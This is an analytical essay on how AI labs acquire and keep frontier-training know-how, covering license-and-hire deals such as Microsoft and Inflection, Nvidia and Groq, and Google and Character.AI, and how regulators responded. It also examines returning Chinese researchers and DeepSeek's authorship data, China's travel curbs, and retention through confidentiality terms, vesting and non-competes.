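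## Taking over a whole team through a license-and-hire deal

If only a team can do the work, a company can try to take on the whole team at once. The traditional way is to buy the startup that employs it. Since 2024, large technology companies have often used a license-and-hire deal instead: they license the startup's technology and hire its key staff, but don't buy the company. Journalists and lawyers also call this a reverse acquihire. (In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer acquires a small company mainly to get its staff.)

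The best-documented example is Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, a startup that made a chatbot called Pi. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), obtained the contracts and many internal documents. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) and American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, by a US think tank, show how the deal worked:

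1. Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's models and other intellectual property. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
2. Microsoft paid another $30 million for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. It made no job offers until it had this promise.
3. Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's staff, and almost everyone accepted. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist.
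4. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.
5. The remaining company appointed new managers and turned to selling AI to businesses. For a transition period, some of the people who had left helped their replacements run the technology.

In a purchase, the buyer gets the whole company, including its debts, lawsuits and unwanted products. With a license-and-hire deal, the buyer can take only the parts it wants. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

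A license-and-hire deal can also be faster than an acquisition, which matters when competitors are making offers to the same researchers. In the US, companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and then wait, normally for 30 days and much longer if officials ask for more information. Hiring people doesn't trigger this rule. A non-exclusive license usually doesn't either, although an exclusive one can count as buying an asset.

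The license also lets the recruits use code and secrets they would normally have to leave behind. Microsoft said it took the license so that Inflection's former staff could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit.

### Seven deals and a stake

The table lists the main license-and-hire deals from March 2024 to August 2026. All the prices include payment for both the technology and access to the staff, and most exclude the recruits' later salaries.

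| Buyer and startup | Date | Price | People who moved | Technology licensed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and almost all the staff, about 70 people | Models and other intellectual property |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not disclosed | The founders and about 66% of the staff | Models and software for AI agents |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion (reported) | Two co-founders and part of the research team | Language-model technology |
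| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion (reported) | Two co-founders and some research staff | Technology for an AI coding tool |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | September 2025 | Over $900 million (reported) | The chief executive and other staff | Technology for connecting AI chips |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion | The founder, the president and other key staff | Designs for chips that run finished models |
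| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion | 109 staff | Software for building models |

The Poolside deal (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*) comes closest to a purchase of training know-how, because the license covers the software Poolside uses to make models. The price works out at $55 million per person, although some of that was for the software.

Nvidia's accounts show a price of $17 billion for the Groq deal, though many reports give $20 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) summarizes the annual filing, which lists $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. Nvidia still owed $986 million of this in July (Nvidia, 2026).

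Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of the price left after the buyer values everything it can identify separately, and under US accounting rules it includes the value of an experienced workforce. So Nvidia probably valued the team and its future work far more than the existing designs. But goodwill also includes any other benefit the buyer expects from the deal, so the $14.4 billion isn't a price for the people alone. The rules also allow goodwill only when a company has acquired a business, which is hard to reconcile with calling the deal a license.

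Meta made a related deal with Scale AI in 2025. It hired Alexandr Wang, bought a large stake in Scale instead of a license, and left the company to operate separately. The deal is a poor example of buying training know-how, though, because Scale supplied data to AI labs and did not train frontier models itself.

### What the teams built next

Several of the teams quickly produced something, usually a new version of what they had been building. At Amazon, a new lab led by David Luan, Adept's former chief executive, released Nova Act in March 2025. Nova Act operates a web browser, the same kind of task Adept had been working on. Google launched Antigravity, a coding tool, in November 2025, four months after it hired Windsurf's founders.

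Nvidia moved even faster. It announced a processor containing Groq's technology on March 16, 2026, less than three months after the deal, according to a letter to the company from US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026). Chips take years to design, so Groq must have done most of the work beforehand. The speed shows the value of acquiring designs together with their designers, but it is weak evidence of how well skill at training models transfers.

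The Inflection team's record is less impressive. The CMA found that the team kept working on consumer AI inside Microsoft, mainly on the Copilot assistant. Microsoft AI released its first large in-house language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, 17 months after the deal. It was not among the leading models, and Mistral's first model had taken only five months. However, Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models in its products, so it had less reason to hurry.

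Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people from each team still work together. The products show that at least part of each team continued its work, but a few key engineers and a good license might have been enough to produce them.

### Noam Shazeer's return to Google

Shazeer's career shows that a buyer may get little time with the person it most wants. He joined Google in 2000 and spent about two decades there (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and later helped build LaMDA, an early chatbot. He left in 2021, frustrated that Google was slow to turn LaMDA into a product (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). He and another LaMDA developer, Daniel De Freitas, then founded Character.AI, which lets users chat with fictional characters.

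Google rehired both of them in August 2024. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*, the deal required Shazeer to return and gave Google non-exclusive rights to the technology, while Character.AI remained a separate company. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) reports that he announced on June 17, 2026, that he was leaving for OpenAI.

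Google kept Shazeer for about 22 months. If it had paid the $2.7 billion only for his time, he would have cost more than $120 million a month. The true figure is lower because Google also got a license and some of his colleagues. Kahn thinks Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal and presumes that any period he was required to stay had ended.

Shazeer may have improved Gemini a great deal, but the public evidence can't show how much Google gained. Gemini 3 was among the best models in the world when it came out in November 2025, but by June 2026 Google's top models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, Kahn notes. Google was also spending far more on computing power than before, and Gemini had other leaders and a very large staff. Shazeer had learned much of what he knew at Google, so the company was partly buying back its own know-how.

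Shazeer's next move may transfer more know-how. eWeek reports that he will lead research on model architecture at OpenAI, and he presumably knows which designs Google tried for Gemini and which ones failed. This time, however, no known license covers Google's secrets.

### Does a team bring more than its members would?

Microsoft and the CMA disagreed about whether Microsoft had bought a business or recruited staff, which the law treats differently. Microsoft argued that it had hired individuals who each chose to resign and accept an offer. Its offers didn't depend on a minimum number of people accepting, and the new recruits worked on Microsoft's products.

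The CMA concluded that the team was worth more together than its members were separately. Recruiting similar people one at a time would not have given Microsoft a group with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" that could start at once. This agrees with the research on stock analysts who moved with teammates. But it was a legal judgment after a first-stage review, in which the CMA needed only to believe that a merger "is or may be the case". The CMA did not measure how much the team produced before and after the move.

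The transition agreement is better evidence, because Inflection still owned all of its code and models yet needed people who had left to help the new staff run them. Some of the know-how was evidently not in the documents. If one engineer had left, colleagues could probably have filled the gap, but nearly everyone left at once.

The license matters too, because it could let a team bring most of what a lone researcher has to leave behind, such as the training software and the evaluation suite. Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters as part of the wider arrangements. If the team had used those clusters before, its knowledge of how to keep them running would still have been useful.

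So a license-and-hire deal very likely transfers more than hiring the same number of unconnected people, but nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the team and how much from the license. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- A buyer could compare people it hired as a team with people it hired singly in the same year, from similar startups and with similar access to computing power. Useful measures include the time to a first successful experiment and the share of people who stay for two years.
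- Outsiders could check whether the same names keep appearing together in the credits of later models. If the buyer splits up the team within a few months, its shared habits can't explain much of what follows.
- Some groups move without a license, as several founders of Thinking Machines did when they went to Meta and OpenAI. If such groups do as well as those that come with a license, the code matters less than the people.
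- The startup left behind keeps the code and loses the people. If it has plenty of money and computing power and still can't improve its models, the missing know-how probably left with the team.

Inflection is a weaker case for the last comparison than it looks, because it chose to change its business after the deal. Its lack of new frontier models therefore doesn't prove that the remaining staff couldn't have built them.

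### How merger regulators have responded

Under UK law, the CMA can review a completed deal only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two businesses must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal becomes public.

An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities and does not have to be a company. The CMA decided that a team with relevant know-how can qualify as an enterprise even without other assets. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not considered a deal of this kind before. The CMA rejected Microsoft's point about individual resignations because the economic result was that the core of the team had moved.

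Inflection had too little turnover, so the case depended on the 25% test. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and estimated that Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of UK web visits to chatbots. Inflection contributed less than 5 percentage points of that share, but any increase was enough to meet the test.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal on September 4, 2024. Pi had few users and was struggling to keep them, competitors could easily copy its features, and none of the potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's models named a feature that made them more attractive than established rivals' models. The decision therefore means that the CMA has power over team hires but would stop few of them. Merger law protects competition between products, so a deal for a startup with excellent researchers but few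 customers will often pass review.

The European Commission never reached a decision on the Inflection deal. Seven EU countries had asked it to review the deal, even though it fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. In September 2024 the EU's top court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that the Commission can't accept such requests from countries that lack the power to review a deal themselves. The seven countries then withdrew their requests. The Commission regarded the deal as a merger under EU law, so the obstacle was Inflection's small revenue rather than the deal's unusual form.

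In January 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was "beginning to examine" whether companies use these deals to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) says officials are also concerned that a deal can cripple a young competitor even if nobody buys the company.

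The FTC could use an existing regulation that Warren and Blumenthal cite, 16 CFR 801.90. Under it, antitrust agencies disregard any device that companies adopt to avoid notifying them of a merger, and look at the substance of the deal instead. Proving that motive is hard, since a buyer can give other reasons for structuring the deal this way, such as speed or not wanting the startup's products.

The Justice Department, which shares merger enforcement with the FTC, opened an investigation into the Groq deal soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

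A fine for failing to notify would hardly matter to a company of Nvidia's size. The maximum penalty in 2025 was about $53,000 a day, or $19 million for a full year, which is about 0.1% of what Nvidia paid. Nvidia agreed to the Poolside deal while the investigation was open, so the scrutiny doesn't seem to have deterred it. As of early December 2026, neither US agency appears to have brought a case against a license-and-hire deal.

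Governments can also object for reasons other than competition, as China did over Meta's purchase of the AI agent startup Manus.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that these deals can hurt the employees the buyer doesn't hire. In a normal purchase, employees who own shares usually get a payment. After a license-and-hire deal, the employees left behind may hold shares in a company that has lost its founders and best researchers. How they fare depends on how the license fee is split between them and investors.

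Defenders of these deals can point to Windsurf. After OpenAI's plan to buy the company collapsed, Google hired the co-founders and part of the research team, and within days Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought the rest. Investors valued Cognition at $48 billion by September 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS*) and at $78 billion by December, when its annual revenue was running above $1.4 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation*).

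Cognition's purchase of Windsurf shows that what a license-and-hire deal leaves behind can be valuable, at least when it includes a popular product. But Cognition already had a successful coding agent, Devin, so its valuation doesn't measure what Windsurf's remaining staff were worth. Windsurf was also lucky to find a buyer so quickly. Inflection, by contrast, began limiting free use of its chatbot, Pi, five months after its team left.

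Critics also argue that the deals weaken competition. Warren and Blumenthal say a non-exclusive license to Groq's designs is worth much less to other companies now that the people who would have improved them work for Nvidia. They add that OpenAI's talks with Groq about using its chips ended after the deal. Their argument depends on the engineers having know-how that the designs don't contain, because otherwise Groq could hire new engineers and continue as before.

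An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the deal shows the American system promoting innovation, rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. A better defense applies to startups that were already struggling. The CMA found that Inflection had put little pressure on its competitors, so consumers probably lost little when its team joined Microsoft. That defense is less convincing for Groq, whose chips were a potential alternative to Nvidia's for running models.

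The last objection is that if founders can make a fortune by leaving, they have less reason to build a company that lasts, and employees have less reason to accept low pay in return for shares. But the chance of such a payout may persuade more people to start companies, and investors may fund riskier ideas if they can recover their money when a product fails.

Employees can partly protect themselves by asking for terms that treat a large license deal like a sale of the company. The buyer also takes a risk, because a founder who has left one company for a better offer may leave again. Google could keep using Character.AI's technology after June 2026, but it no longer had Shazeer to develop it.

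## Judging how much returning researchers explain China's frontier models

Most of the best-documented moves between AI labs were inside the US. Governments worry more about researchers who go back to China, because their know-how reaches a rival country as well as a rival company. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the leading ones. One explanation is that researchers learned to train such models in the US and took the skill home. The other is that Chinese universities and companies trained their own people, who learned by building one model after another.

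If returnees were the main cause, we would expect the leading papers' core authors to have worked abroad, ideally at a lab that had already trained a comparable model, and companies without such people to lag behind. If training researchers in China was the main cause, we would expect most core authors to have spent their careers there, and the same people to appear on papers about a series of improving models. A home-trained team may still have learned a lot from abroad through papers, open-weight models and distillation.

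### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek is a good test case because it names hundreds of contributors. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, for all 223 people credited as authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. They reconstructed careers from the institutions these researchers listed on their publications. Their June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

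| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Of these, only Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 with records | 10 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had never worked or studied outside China, as far as these records show. Zegart and Johnston see two problems for the US: it trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who never work or study in the US.

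The best evidence that DeepSeek's researchers developed their skills in China is how long the core team has stayed together. The same 31 people worked on every paper from January 2024 to April 2026. All four core contributors to the company's 2024 coding model were also core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made it famous seven months later. This continuity is what we would expect if the researchers learned by doing, and it also helps the team keep know-how that no member holds alone.

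But the core team also seems to be more international than the rest. Only 10 of its 31 members had purely Chinese records, compared with more than half of all authors. The core team is the better group to look at because nearly all of its members are researchers or engineers, while the full list includes people who label data or handle business and compliance (about a quarter of the V3 report's authors). However, the core team's records aren't very reliable.

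### Mistaken identities and missing jobs

Anyone who worked on all seven papers also worked on the first five. Both core teams have 31 members, so they must be the same people. Yet 14 of them had purely Chinese records in 2025 and only 10 did in 2026. A few may have taken posts abroad in the 14 months between, but more likely OpenAlex changed its records.

Matching papers to authors in OpenAlex is difficult because many Chinese names are identical in Latin letters. The 2025 study's list of US affiliations includes the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a children's hospital and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licenses. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the US, although by public accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. Some of these records almost certainly belong to other people with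 the same names.

Errors like this could also produce one of the main findings, that the 80 authors with a US affiliation in the 2026 update averaged 4,108 citations, the most of any group. When a catalog merges two people's records, the combined record has more affiliations and more citations than either original, so it is more likely to show both foreign ties and a high citation count. Many of these authors may really be distinguished, but the citation gap is poor evidence that time in the US made them better. Even with perfect records, a gap could appear because strong students are more likely to get into American universities.

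Affiliations were also missing for 85 of the 356 authors in 2026 (24%), up from 10% a year earlier. The home-trained share would be 65% if all 85 had worked only in China and 41% if none had. Zegart and Johnston thought the authors without records in 2025 were probably junior, which makes the higher figure more plausible.

The update's finding that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China is not a return rate, because the sample leaves out most of those who didn't return. A Chinese researcher who stays in California will usually never appear on a DeepSeek paper. The Carnegie Endowment's follow-up, which began with people working in the US, found that only a tenth had gone back after six years. Oddly, nearly 30% of the mobile DeepSeek authors appear to be outside China. Some may have left the company, and others are probably different people with the same names. The update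 also reports that the length of a stay in the US did not predict who returned, but only 13 authors had spent five or more years there.

Publication records are weakest as evidence of what people learned, which matters most here. They miss jobs and internships that led to no paper. They can also make a short visit look like a year in the US, and 31 of the 49 authors with US ties in the 2025 study had them for only one year.

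The study contains no sign that DeepSeek's staff learned to train frontier models at an American lab. Of the 65 US institutions on the 2025 list, Google is the only one that trains frontier models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't appear. Google appears once, as an author's current affiliation, so if the match is right, that person probably went from DeepSeek to Google. The list could miss someone who worked at one of these companies without publishing.

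### A doctorate or a job at a frontier lab

The best-known returnees work at other companies. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before he founded Moonshot. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. (A different Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google, so a database can easily confuse the two.) Wu Yonghui, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research in its Seed team. Yao and Wu are clear examples of high-profile moves from Western AI companies to Chinese ones, although *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says that nobody had publicly reported such a move.

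These three people could not have brought the same things. Yang finished his doctorate in 2019, the year before OpenAI published GPT-3, and founded Moonshot in 2023. He can't have taken home the methods American labs developed between those years. He brought research experience, including well-known papers on language models written with Google researchers, and the judgment and contacts that come with it. That skill lasts for years, but anyone with a good doctorate in the field has some of it, including people who studied in Beijing.

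Yao and Wu worked inside frontier labs until shortly before they moved, so they would have known about recent unpublished methods and failed experiments. That makes them much closer to the people the claim describes.

The timing suggests, though, that veterans of frontier labs are not the main explanation. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Yao or Wu started their new jobs. They may help explain what Tencent and ByteDance did later, but not how China first came close to the frontier.

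Their later effect is also hard to measure. Tencent hired about 30 people from ByteDance around the same time, so any improvement in its models could have come from those hires. ByteDance already had a large research team and one of the biggest computing budgets in China. Neither company passes the checks for new money and a fair comparison.

Yao may have changed Tencent's goals as much as its methods. Chinese companies had mostly concentrated on applications, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward US path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a repost of a news report. Yao said he wanted to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China, AGI being AI with human-level or greater capabilities. A company that decides to spend heavily on general models may improve even if its new chief scientist brings no secrets. But DeepSeek had made AGI its goal from the start, so a Chinese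 company could adopt that goal without a returnee.

Moonshot and DeepSeek have both trained models near the frontier, but only Moonshot is led by a returnee. Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, so Moonshot built on the work of a mostly home-trained team. Comparing two companies can't settle how much returnees matter, and DeepSeek has some returnees too. But training a model near the frontier evidently didn't require a founder with foreign training or, as far as anyone can tell, a group of veterans from an American frontier lab.

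### How many go back, and why

The number of researchers returning to China has grown a great deal. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research center on China's economy, counts ethnically Chinese scientists in chemistry, physics and the life sciences who published in the most selective journals and moved from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. It reports 31 in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 moved over the whole period, more than half of them from the US.

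Most Chinese graduates of US doctoral programs still stay in the country for years. In the early 2000s, more than nine in ten of those with science and engineering doctorates were still in the US five years later. For more recent graduates the figure is about 83%, so the share who left within five years has roughly doubled, from under 10% to about 17%.

No equally long data series seems to exist for AI, but The Economist's figures also show a growing share of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees returning to China.

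A drop in arrivals to the US does not measure returns to China, although people often cite it as evidence of them. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI report, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the past year. These figures imply that arrivals a year earlier were still at about 55% of their 2017 level (0.11 ÷ 0.20). Such a sudden drop may partly reflect records that lag behind people's moves. More researchers were still entering the US than leaving it.

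Researchers give several reasons for going back:

- **Good work is available in China.** A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, in the article that KrASIA republished, that it was now possible to work at the frontier there too.
- **They feel insecure in the US.** Students in the same article worried about visas and a tense atmosphere toward China.
- **They expect to be passed over for promotion.** Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* describes a "bamboo ceiling" for Asian staff at American employers.
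- **China offers some of them their own institute.** Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a generously funded one in Beijing. He had felt that his ideas were marginal in the US, and they were not about scaling up language models, so his return does little to explain Chinese frontier models.

Pay is often a reason not to return to China, since Silicon Valley packages are frequently two or three times those at big Chinese technology companies, according to Times Higher Education. These accounts come from interviews rather than a representative survey, so they don't show which reason matters most.

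The first reason also complicates the returnee explanation. Matt Sheehan, who led the Carnegie follow-up, told Nikkei Asia that China offered very few chances to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago, but lots in 2025. If people return because Chinese labs have become good, then part of the return flow is a result of China's progress. An analyst who saw both rise together could easily mistake which caused which.

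### Do returnees improve the people around them?

Counting authors could understate the effect of returnees if returnees make their home-trained colleagues better researchers. The best recent evidence on this comes from *Brain Circulation and Knowledge Creation*, a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou that the SCCEI brief summarizes. They used more than 600,000 papers published from 2003 to 2022 by over 1.2 million scholars. They inferred ethnicity from names and counted ethnically Chinese scientists as returnees if their affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. They scored each scientist's work by its citations, adjusted for coauthors and compared with the citations of others publishing that year.

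They first looked at local scientists who wrote a paper with a returnee for the first time. All of these scientists already had coauthors outside China, which helps separate the effect of working with a returnee from the general benefit of working with foreigners. The local scientists' scores rose by about 8% in the year of the first joint paper and were about 15% higher three years later.

Part of the 8% may be the returnee's own contribution to the joint paper. The 15% is better evidence of learning, although the two may have kept writing together. Scientists also choose their co-authors, and a returnee may prefer a local colleague whose work is already improving, just as firms hire inventors whose patents they already use. The trend in scores before the first joint paper would help show whether this happened. Ru and colleagues got similar results with several statistical methods, so it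 is reasonable to think that returnees caused at least some of the gain.

The second result is larger and harder to interpret as causal. Among local scientists who had never written with a returnee or a foreign coauthor, one additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17% in the quality of their work. If every returnee had that effect, five of them would more than double the quality of these scientists' work (1.17⁵ ≈ 2.2). The gain is also larger than for scientists who worked directly with a returnee, although know-how should pass most easily between people who work together.

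The two groups differ, so this isn't a contradiction. But a simpler explanation is that returnees go to institutions that are growing. A university that has just received money for new laboratories can attract scientists from abroad and improve its existing staff's work at the same time. Ru and colleagues accounted for how strong each institution already was, but this doesn't fully solve the problem if some were improving faster than others. A better test could use China's recruitment programs to compare institutions whose candidates narrowly won a grant to return with those whose candidates narrowly missed one.

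It is also unclear whether either result applies to AI. The gains depended heavily on the field, since they were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences. The study has no data on staff at AI labs, who share code and a computing cluster, whereas chemists share a bench and can watch each other work.

An older study suggests that returnees and home training partly overlap as explanations. Tian (2016), in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, found that returnees whose degrees were Chinese rather than foreign drove the growth of China's research output. Someone who learns the basics in Beijing, spends a few years in an American laboratory and then goes home fits both explanations.

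Researchers who never return can help China too. Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, found that papers by Chinese researchers abroad and papers from China were more likely to cite each other. They conclude that these researchers contributed to China's scientific catch-up between 2000 and 2015. Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, argue that bringing scientists home may not be in China's interest, since it can benefit from them while they work abroad. This is less convincing for frontier AI because, unlike a professor in California who publishes with colleagues in Beijing, an OpenAI employee can't openly share an unpublished training method with them.

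### China's own limits on leaving

Beijing also seems to believe that people carry valuable know-how, since it has begun to restrict some of their foreign travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before traveling abroad (ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba*, 2026). China had long had such rules for nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned firms. Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their trips, but didn't necessarily need permission. Officials decide whom to restrict by their importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer.

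According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the rule now also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the list of people affected.

A separate regulation on leaving and entering the country took effect on September 15. It lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed length, whereas bans for illegal border crossing last from six months to three years. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analyzed the regulation, stress that it requires a violation, so officials can't use it against someone just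 for working at an AI company. The travel approvals that Bloomberg described seem to restrict people on just that basis, so they must rest on some other power or on informal pressure. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, had found no reported use of the technology provision by November 6.

China's new rules on outbound investment, in force since July 1, treat know-how most explicitly as an export. Where China prohibits the export of a technology, the rules also restrict sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad. A company therefore can't get around an export ban by sending someone who knows the technology instead of sending the documents.

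The Manus case shows how far Beijing will go to keep a promising company and its founders. The startup began in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of its co-founders from leaving the country while they investigated the deal, and later ordered Meta to undo it. Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, so Beijing can't have been worried only about losing the skill of training frontier models.

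This makes the travel rules weaker evidence for the claim. A government might restrict travel to protect secrets that researchers know, or to keep their future work. The rule for families fits the desire to keep their future work better, since a spouse rarely knows how to train a model, but a researcher whose family has to stay behind is more likely to come home. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published many of their methods and released open-weight models. If Beijing still wants to keep their staff in China, it must value something that the papers don't contain, but that could be skill and future discoveries rather than secrets.

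The limits may also reduce the number of returnees. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking about a job in Beijing now has to consider that they and their family may find it hard to leave again. Engineers in China who want an international career have a reason to go abroad early, before officials decide they are important.

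## Holding on to know-how through contracts, pay and trade-secret law

Beijing can stop a researcher at the border, but a company has to rely on contracts, money and the courts. Confidentiality terms bind employees from their first day, and stock paid in installments makes leaving expensive. Notice periods, paid leave and non-compete clauses (promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving) can delay the next job. The company can also sue after the person has left.

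### Confidentiality terms, and where skill ends

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, an engineer who helped train its Grok models, shows what a frontier lab asks its staff to sign. The agreement covers code, data, "know-how" and any other non-public information that a competitor could use against xAI. It still applies after the employee leaves. Leavers must return documents, delete copies from their own devices, let xAI check that they have done so, and sign a certificate if xAI asks for one.

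Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The law doesn't protect general skill and experience, which people may use anywhere, even if they gained all of it at their last employer's expense. English courts distinguish secrets from skill in a similar way, as in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). A contract can't extend the protection far, at least in California, where an appeals court in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020) refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a former employee out of his own field.

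Trade-secret law distinguishes a lab's secrets from an engineer's general skill, and handling loss spikes can involve both. Suppose a lab has found that when a certain statistic passes a certain value, cutting the learning rate by 30% for 2,000 steps prevents a collapse. That rule is precise, useful and unpublished, so it is probably a trade secret, and an engineer who has memorized it cannot legally use it for a competitor. The same engineer has watched dozens of training runs and can often tell from the shape of the loss curve whether a spike will pass, which is a skill they can use at any employer.

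Engineers are free to take most tacit know-how to a new employer because nobody can describe it well enough to claim it as a trade secret. A growing number of courts require companies to identify their secrets with "sufficient particularity", according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary. A lab can't do that for an engineer's feel for loss curves when the engineer can't put it into words. The engineer can't leave this feel behind either, so a court order not to use it would effectively bar them from working.

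Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify as either a trade secret or general experience. The exact settings that made a large run collapse could be a trade secret. After a year, though, an engineer may remember only that the approach seemed unpromising, which sounds much more like general experience.

Confidentiality terms fail when a recruit quietly uses a secret from memory, and the old employer will rarely find out. The new employer might notice that the recruit chose an unusual setting without any test runs to support it. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's checklist, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise companies that hire from competitors to have recruits confirm that they hold no confidential information from their old employer. Recruits can check their laptops for files before confirming this, but they have no similar way to check what they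 remember.

### Pay that arrives later

Technology companies usually grant stock that vests, meaning the employee comes to own it in stages, often over four years. A researcher with $8 million of stock vesting evenly over four years gives up $4 million by leaving after two. A competitor can offer an extra $4 million to make up the loss, so vesting makes the researcher more expensive to hire but doesn't prevent the move. A company with Meta's budget can easily afford that, but a startup may not be able to.

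Labs also pay people to stay. In August 2025, during Meta's hiring campaign, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving research and engineering staff special bonuses, paid in installments over two years and worth millions of dollars for some of them.

Retention pay stops giving employees a reason to stay once they have the money. xAI helped Li sell about $7 million of his stock in the summer of 2025, partly to keep him. He received the last $2.2 million on July 25. According to the complaint, he copied xAI's files that day and resigned three days later. But a lab that never lets staff sell will find it harder to recruit, since private stock is worth less to people who can't sell it. If departures cluster just after vesting dates, bonuses and share sales, the pay is only delaying them.

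California has also limited one form of retention pay. For contracts signed from January 1, 2026, AB 692 bans most terms that make workers repay money because they quit. Under certain conditions, employers can still reclaim part of a signing bonus from someone who leaves within two years. Unvested stock seems to be unaffected, because the employee never owned it.

### Paid leave and non-competes in three places

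Li left xAI four days after resigning and was due to start at OpenAI 18 days later, on August 19, 2025. The wait between jobs can be much longer in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some UK staff to non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers to a year, and that it paid some of them during that time. Google said it used such terms selectively. Many British employers also use garden leave, in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll through a notice period but does no work.

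The length of the gap matters because secrets go out of date. If Shlegeris's rough guess of a 2.5-month lead is right, most of an insider's lead would survive a 22-day gap, and little or none would survive a year. Experience lasts much longer, so a year of leave does more to protect a lab's recent secrets than to keep a researcher's experience from helping a rival. Leave also covers knowledge in someone's head, and no one has to prove what that person knows.

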